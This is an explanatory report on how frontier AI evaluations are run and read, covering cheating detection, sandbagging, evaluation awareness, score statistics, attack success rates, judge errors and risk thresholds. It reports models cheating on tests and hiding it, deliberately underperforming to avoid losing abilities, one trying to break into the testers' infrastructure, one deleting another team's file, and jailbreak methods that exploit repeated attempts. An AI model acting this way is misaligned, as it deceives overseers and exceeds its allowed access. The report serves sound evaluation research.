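METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and its task suite is in any case unreliable above 16 hours. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. A developer that did not have to disclose its rule could quote the highest figure when advertising the model and the lowest when arguing that it is safe. Ideally, the developer would choose the rule before seeing the results, and publish the alternatives as METR did.

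### Detecting cheating

Rules about cheating do not help if testers miss it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Testers could not rely on the models' written reasoning either, because it often did not mention the cheating.

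AISI counted attempts with an AI monitor that reads the full record of each run. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds. For its published capability results, AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand, which takes time that testers often lack before a release.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks and automatically records when a model uses one, so counting their use does not require a human or AI judge. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but testers still have to look for the ones they did not think of.

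### Differences between models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

If these rates carried over to a capability test, skipping the audit would barely change Astra's score but could make Gemini 3.8 Flash's meaningless. An unaudited comparison would favour the model that cheats more. The developer is a poor predictor of the risk, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

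The estimates are imprecise, so small differences in rank mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

It is less certain how far these rates apply to other tests. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but doesn't inflate a benchmark score. Rankings also change from one test to another. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In AISI's cyber tests, however, the same model cheated in 12.6% of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating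 cheated*. A low rate on a public tracker therefore doesn't replace checking the runs behind a particular score.

### Broken questions

Some test questions have a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unstated requirement. These faults limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and one that scores 99% has probably seen the answer keys.

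Broken questions matter most for claims about high reliability. METR cites them as one reason it does not publish a 99% time horizon, since a few faulty tasks could determine the result. Using human testers gives METR some protection, because a task that a person has completed under the same conditions is at least solvable.

A fault can also raise the score, as when a variable name in OpenAI's protein test gave away the number of correct answers. An impossible task can lead a model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that no model could solve it, and the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

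Repairing a benchmark can introduce bias. Developers naturally look for faulty questions among the ones their model got wrong. If they remove faulty questions only from that group, the score can only go up. A fair check also covers a sample of the questions the model got right, and applies the same corrections to every model compared.

### Refusals

The same refusal can look like a failure in a capability test and a success in a safeguard test. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 20. Its score is 60% if testers count refusals as wrong and 75% if they leave them out. Leaving them out assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Counting every refusal as correct, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, gives an upper limit of 80%. A reader who knows the number of refusals can work out all three scores. For a claim that a model lacks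 a dangerous ability, the upper limit is the score to compare with the threshold.

### Sandbagging

Testers can see and count refusals, but a model that deliberately gives wrong answers looks the same as one that doesn't know the right ones. To detect this sandbagging, testers give the model a reason to do badly and compare its score with its score on the same test without that reason.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has seen models respond to such incentives. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having abilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal.

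Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5 had a more reassuring result. The model learned from the context that high scores might lead developers to remove abilities or block its release. It still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the samples from the second test, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour and motives. Apollo found such signs in 0% of samples in the comparison condition, which had no incentive to underperform.

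Despite the suspicion, the result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag whenever it has an obvious reason to. Even if all the wrong answers were in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model would still have answered over 99% of those samples correctly.

It is weaker evidence about what the model would do when it believes the stakes are real. A model may answer honestly because it recognises a sandbagging test. The 0% in the comparison condition suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive, which the test can't work without. In some of the samples without clear signs, the model may also have suspected a test without writing that down. The questions were easy enough for the model to get nearly all of them right, so the result may not extend to the difficult, dangerous tasks on which a developer would most want to rule out sandbagging.

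### Evaluation awareness

Testers mostly detect evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "verbalized" awareness, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have noticed a test. A falling rate of verbalized awareness could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the models still suspect a test but no longer mention it.

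Even when the reasoning is available, it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one phase of experimental training, a model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may also misunderstand the test. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted, and in about 70% of those samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring, according to the news site Forkast. It could still have behaved differently than in ordinary use, but not necessarily in a way that made it look safer.

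This is why just saying that a model "showed evaluation awareness" is of little use. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that such claims need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Apollo's GPT-5.5 result comes close, with a threshold for the signs, a rate and a comparison condition. But the rate doesn't establish whether awareness changed the answers. To find out, testers would need to vary how realistic the test looks while keeping the task and incentives the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

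Good results are also harder to interpret when a model might be concealing misbehaviour. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. This reassured METR somewhat, because it thought OpenAI would probably have caught anything worse. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Better training would also reduce these faults. METR does not think testing before release can determine which explanation is right, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

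## Uncertainty, sample size and comparisons between scores

A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might have scored 79 or 88 on another 100 questions of the same kind. Its answers to the same 100 questions can also vary from run to run, which might change the score. The score is an estimate, and readers need to know how far off it could be. They often can't tell, because few of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks used statistics to compare results.

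*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts old methods for calculating uncertainty to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical set of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the score the model would get if it answered every question in that set.

### How precise a single score is

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and that target. For questions marked right or wrong, with s as the score and n as the number of questions, it is

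SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 83 out of 100, this gives √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. Miller's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 76% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%, runs from about 74% to 89%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real test results, and the Wilson interval was one of the two best for right-or-wrong data. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target.

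Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. Tests of AI agents often have very few trials, so their intervals are wide. For example, GPT-5.5 has one result of one success in ten attempts on AISI's simulated network (an interval of about 2% to 40%) and another of three in ten (about 11% to 60%).

### Comparing two scores

Suppose a second model scores 87% on a different set of 100 similar questions. The standard error of the difference combines the two separate errors:

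SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the second model's four-point lead runs from −6 to +14. If the two models were equally good, a gap of four points or more in either direction would still appear in about 43% of such comparisons. The result gives almost no reason to prefer the second model.

A tester can work out in advance how many questions would settle the matter. The usual aim is to detect a real gap 80% of the time, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. Those two choices contribute the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 to the formula:

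n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.04² ≈ 1,250 questions per model

With about 600 questions per model, the tester would miss a real four-point gap half the time. Detecting a two-point gap takes more than 5,000 questions per model, because the sample-size formula squares the gap.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use when they have no access to a proper test is too strict. With 1,000 questions per model, the intervals for 83% and 87% would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which overlap slightly. Yet the interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero. The overlap check ignores how unlikely it is that both scores are far off in opposite directions at once.

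A paired analysis is more precise still. When both models answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the luck cancels out of the difference. The gain depends on how often the models disagree. If only the first model is right on 5% of questions and only the second is right on 9%, the tester needs about 680 questions instead of 1,250. That level of disagreement is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to s(1 − s), the variance for one model alone.

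A four-point difference on 100 questions is not statistically significant, even with a paired comparison. In the most favourable case, the second model gets four questions right that the first gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how counting benchmark wins can mislead. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks, but a paired analysis finds a significant difference only on the third, where Galleon scores higher.

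| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

If two equally good models are compared on 20 separate benchmarks at the 5% significance level, on average one benchmark will show a "significant" difference by chance, so the analysis needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

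Pairing also requires each model's result on every question. A developer that has only a rival's published average can't pair the results, and neither can a reader who has only the two averages. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors, and the correlation between the models' scores.

### Grouped questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, and in many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong.

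To allow for this, Miller uses clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pairing of a question i with a different question j from the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If all the questions in a group always have the same result, the group counts as a single question. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models.

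| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The clustered standard error for DROP is three times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions are only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The correction hardly matters for RACE-H, which a reader could not have guessed from the number of questions. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. In safety tests, rewordings of one harmful request form a group, as do repeated attempts at one task.

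### Repeated runs

Running each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise. If V_q is the variance that comes from the choice of questions and V_a the variance that comes from the model's changing answers, then with K runs per question

variance of the score = (V_q + V_a/K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the second term. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. In that example, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

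Averaging helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the luck in the choice of questions and most of the remaining noise comes from variation in the models' answers, which averaging can reduce. Wang calculates that, without pairing or averaging, two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4.

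Some testers instead run the whole benchmark several times and report how much the average varies. This does not measure the chance variation from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run of 100 true-or-false questions, and get 50 and 52 right. Repeated runs would show no variation, although a gap of two questions is well within chance. A single run, on the other hand, does not show how much a model's score varies between runs. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

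Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, makes its answers more consistent but can also change its average score. Miller advises against doing this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of being right at normal temperature becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In one of Miller's examples, the change raises the average score from 67% to 75% with no gain in ability.

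### Performance on the test and beyond it

The luck in the choice of questions matters for some claims but not others. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that report writers often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Claims about what a model can do nearly always concern generalized accuracy. Its confidence intervals are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

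Keller and colleagues also tested a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It gave similar scores to simple averaging and narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method can also distinguish between results with similar average scores. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set asks about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to change their answers to the logic questions from one run to the next. A user who can rerun a question and check the answer would therefore gain more on the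 logic questions.

### What zero failures prove

Safety tests often end without a single failure. Suppose a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The test therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but it is still compatible with a rate of 1%. After n clean trials, the upper bound is

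1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At a failure rate of 1%, a service that received a million such requests would comply with 10,000 of them. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures. If the original 300 trials had included one failure, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 300 requests are really 30 rewordings each of ten requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, the test has only ten trials and the bound is 26%.
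- The requests are representative of those the model will receive. Refusals of 300 blunt requests put no limit on how often a skilled attacker would succeed.
- The judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.
- The model behaves in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness or a change in safeguards could make this false.

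Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the same arithmetic to determine which safety claims a benchmark can support. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, which is useful evidence about common failures.

A test run with no failures is much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Suppose a developer says that it has halved a model's failure rate, and a sceptic thinks the rate is unchanged. If the old rate was 1%, a clean run on 520 requests shifts the odds in the developer's favour by a factor of about 14. If the old rate was 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, because the model would probably have passed either way. Even a clean run on 100,000 requests less than doubles the odds if the old rate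 was below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic misuse is that rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

Making a test better at telling safe models from unsafe ones helps more than making it larger. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If such a campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The developer who claimed to have halved a 0.1% failure rate would need about 4,400 clean requests to get equally strong evidence. But a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones barely distinguishes the two. These percentages are invented, and to measure the real ones, testers would have to try the campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Few such models are available for the worst harms.

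### Attack success rates

When attacks succeed, developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain prohibited behaviour that a judge counts as successful. They use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound.

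The researchers, all at Microsoft, distinguish an estimate from its estimand, the real quantity the estimate is meant to capture. Here the estimate is the observed success rate, and the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, what kinds of harmful goals attackers have, and what resources and access they can use.

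A sound comparison needs conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The comparison also needs measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. If either condition fails, confidence intervals can't fix the comparison, and running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

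### The number of attempts

Conceptual coherence often fails because testers allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with their own attack and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the established attack. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

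The effect of repeated attempts on the success rate depends on how success is spread across requests. If every request has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2% no matter how often the attacker tries.

| How success is spread | Rate with one attempt | Rate with 50 attempts |
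|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| A fifth of requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 20% |
| 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

A reader who sees only the single-attempt rate can't tell these cases apart, although an attacker who keeps trying would find the first model far easier to exploit. A developer can show the difference by publishing the rates for one attempt and for a stated larger number of attempts, or the results for each request.

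The same effect appeared in the researchers' own experiments. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and repeated this at many settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. As randomness increased, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose, while the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and 49 attempts make at least one success much more likely than a single attempt does. The pattern was less clean in the smaller 7B version of the model, where the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably.

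A second experiment undermines some claims that sophisticated attacks are effective. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks on eight models. They reported the attacks' success rates over about 50 attempts, but their baseline tried each plain request only once. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, it reached 83%. The best attack in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

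### Whether the requests are harmful

An attack success rate is also misleading if complying with the requests would do no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. They reported that attacks on political requests succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy probably in force at the time. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several requests asked only whether the model *could* produce campaign material, so a model that answered "yes" and asked for more details might have counted as broken.

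Requests can also differ in difficulty between subjects. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may mean only that the requests about adult content were milder. The comparison is sounder if both sets of requests reflect what users really ask, because the rates then show how often the model misbehaves on each subject in ordinary use.

### Errors by the judge

People can't read every response in a large test, so the judge is often another language model. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate that testers should expect to see is

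reported rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

If the true success rate is 1% and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the judge will correctly count 0.9% of all attempts as successes (90% × 1%) and wrongly count another 4.95% (5% × 99%). The reported success rate will be about 5.9%, and only about 15% of the reported successes will be real.

This judge would also hide most of the benefit of a better safeguard. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.4%, and even a perfect safeguard would appear to fail 5% of the time. When attacks usually work, the same judge would understate the success rate, so a true rate of 80% would appear as 73%.

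Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this by running the formula backwards:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 gives back the true 1%. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which testers estimate by having people label a sample of the responses. When successes are rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. If the testers estimated the specificity at 96%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and if they estimated it at 94%, the rate would be below zero. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 unsuccessful attacks labelled by people.

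The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + α² × v(1 − v)/m₁] / (v + c − 1)²

where r is the reported rate, v the sensitivity, c the specificity and α the corrected rate. The judge alone has scored n responses, and people have labelled m₀ real failures and m₁ real successes. Running more attacks shrinks only the first term. With 200 labelled failures, the example's corrected rate would be uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction even if the developer ran a million attacks. For rare harms, it may be better for people to check every response that the judge flags, along with a sample of those it doesn't.

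### When the judge treats models differently

A judge's errors can depend on how a model writes, which can lead it to rank models incorrectly. If it made the same errors on every model, the ranking would usually still be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that models sometimes give answers that sound harmful but are false, and that these can mislead judges.

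A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on two models succeed exactly half the time and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Its errors are more often missed successes on the first model and false alarms on the second. The reported attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the first model look clearly safer even though attacks succeed equally often on both.

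The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In published results that the researchers cite, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. A tester can't tell from these rates which model was safer without knowing how often each judge was wrong about each model.

Correcting the rates can make a comparison worse if the testers measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09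 for the other's. Correcting the biology results with shared error rates produced a comparison that favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

The correction divides by J, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when J is small. Fiedler advises testers to estimate J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before they rely on a corrected comparison. The shortcut then saves much less work, because people have to label a sample of every model's answers. Fiedler recommends treating all the estimates with more caution when J is low, since switching to another correction formula often won't be enough.

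## From test scores to a conclusion about risk

Even an accurate score is of little use until the developer connects it to a way somebody could cause harm. That takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can invalidate the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented report on whether a model could help novices make a biological weapon. The table follows their example and adds a way each step could go wrong.

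| Step | In the example | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A small group with at most a science undergraduate degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen | The likelier attacker is a trained biologist |
| Ability the threat requires | Expert advice on specialised laboratory techniques | Novices fail for another reason, such as clumsy hands |
| Test | Multiple-choice questions on fixing failed experiments | About 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would not need |
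| Threshold | 60%, the score of science undergraduates | The undergraduates were rushed or did not try |
| Result | The model's score | The harness was weak, or the answers had leaked |
| Conclusion | Below 60%, the model very probably lacks the ability; at 60% or above, it needs more testing | The developer treats a low score as proof of safety in general |

### Ruling a danger out or in

In the example, a low score supports a stronger conclusion than a high score because the test is much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but a model that answers them well may still be a poor guide. Suppose that 95% of models with the dangerous ability would reach 60% on the test, and so would half of the models without it. For a reader who starts at even odds, a score below 60% cuts the probability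 that the model has the ability to about 9%, while a higher score raises it only to about 66%.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability only if models without that ability would fail it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities came close to this standard. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical because the model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

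This conclusion requires little inference, because the model did in the test almost exactly what the developer fears it could do outside it. The model did this on two systems, while the first condition says "many", so the developer has to judge whether it could do the same on more. Assuming that it could is fairly safe, because if the assumption is wrong, the result is unnecessary safeguards.

Developers should fix the threshold before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a high score should not count. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose when they set each threshold, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. Reed and colleagues found no concrete conditions of this kind in the three 2025 model reports they examined. They accept that developers may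 have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of applying a formula. As a compromise, they propose that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and revise it openly if their understanding changes.

A result in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why reports should also state whether a test can establish a danger or only rule it out. A version of the model without safeguards was tested on running online influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people beforehand. If a high score could not have established the danger, the test could only have ruled it out, and this result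 did not rule it out.

### Human baselines

Thresholds often come from people's scores, so errors in measuring people carry over to the conclusion about the model. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on guidance by Wei and colleagues (2025), ask who the people were, how the testers recruited and motivated them, how much time and which tools they had, and whether they took the same test as the model.

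In their invented example of good reporting, 15 biologists with doctorates, mostly from the United States, took the test with eight hours and internet access but no AI. They earned $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They averaged 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%, so a model that scored 70% would not clearly have beaten them. The comparison also depends on what "expert" means, since the microbiologists in the example averaged 71% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58% on questions about delivering them.

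If the people tested for a human baseline are rushed or bored, they score too low, which makes the model look more capable than it is. A developer therefore benefits from a weak baseline when advertising its model and from a strong one when arguing that the model is harmless.

Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to compare AI with human abilities in general. That sample would not help decide whether a model can replace a virologist. The paper also recommends giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools, which can be hard to do. In an RNA design task for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic told the human participants to spend at most two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and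 a million tokens, and there is no agreed way to determine which side had more resources.

Developers often borrow human scores from the papers that introduced a benchmark, and those papers can give little detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, with no human baseline. Readers could see that the new model was better than the old ones, but not whether any of them was good enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

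One of these comparisons is uneven because the experts had taken the harder, multiple-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, while Gemini took the single-answer version. This makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should. But Reed and colleagues report this mismatch for only one of the six tests, and the overall pattern would hold without that test. Scores well below the experts' could have helped to rule out a danger, but Gemini's scores were too high for that.

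### The case against the 2025 reports

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that this problem was widespread. He said developers published strong results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four tests of biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The model had nearly saturated one and matched or clearly beat experts on the others. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why it placed them just below that level or what result would have put them above it.

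Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help users through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published only the six multiple-choice results. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought Gemini was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which ones determined its conclusion about risk. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This was little evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe, since Anthropic believed that Opus 4 might be dangerous. In an earlier report, Anthropic had called one set of biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it used the tests again and stated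 that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier warning.

The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level hacking challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, two of which the predecessor had already passed. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, even without a stated threshold. He also argued that weak elicitation made many of the published scores too low.

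### Replies, and the reports of 2026

The developers' best defence is that expert-level answers do not necessarily help a novice. Stein-Perlman thought that o3's results seemed to show dangerous abilities, but tests of knowledge and troubleshooting cannot establish that. Later experiments with people support the developers' defence, but the developers needed to make this argument in their own reports and explain why they set the threshold where they did.

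Confidentiality is a weaker defence. Some test questions and red-teaming results could help an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold them if an outside body confirms the details. But Stein-Perlman mainly wanted an account of how the company interprets its results and what would change its mind, and most of that could be public.

A developer can also avoid the argument by assuming that its model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. This works well for Opus 4 because the decision no longer depends on proving that an ability is absent. It did not cover Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards. A developer that takes this approach also has to show that the safeguards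 work and that the model is below the next level up.

Some reports from 2026 explain their thresholds better. For Astra, OpenAI published a threshold for each of its four tests at the Critical biological level. Readers can dispute those numbers, which they could not do with o3. But they still cannot tell from OpenAI's concluding sentence what the company would have decided if Astra had passed one of the four tests.

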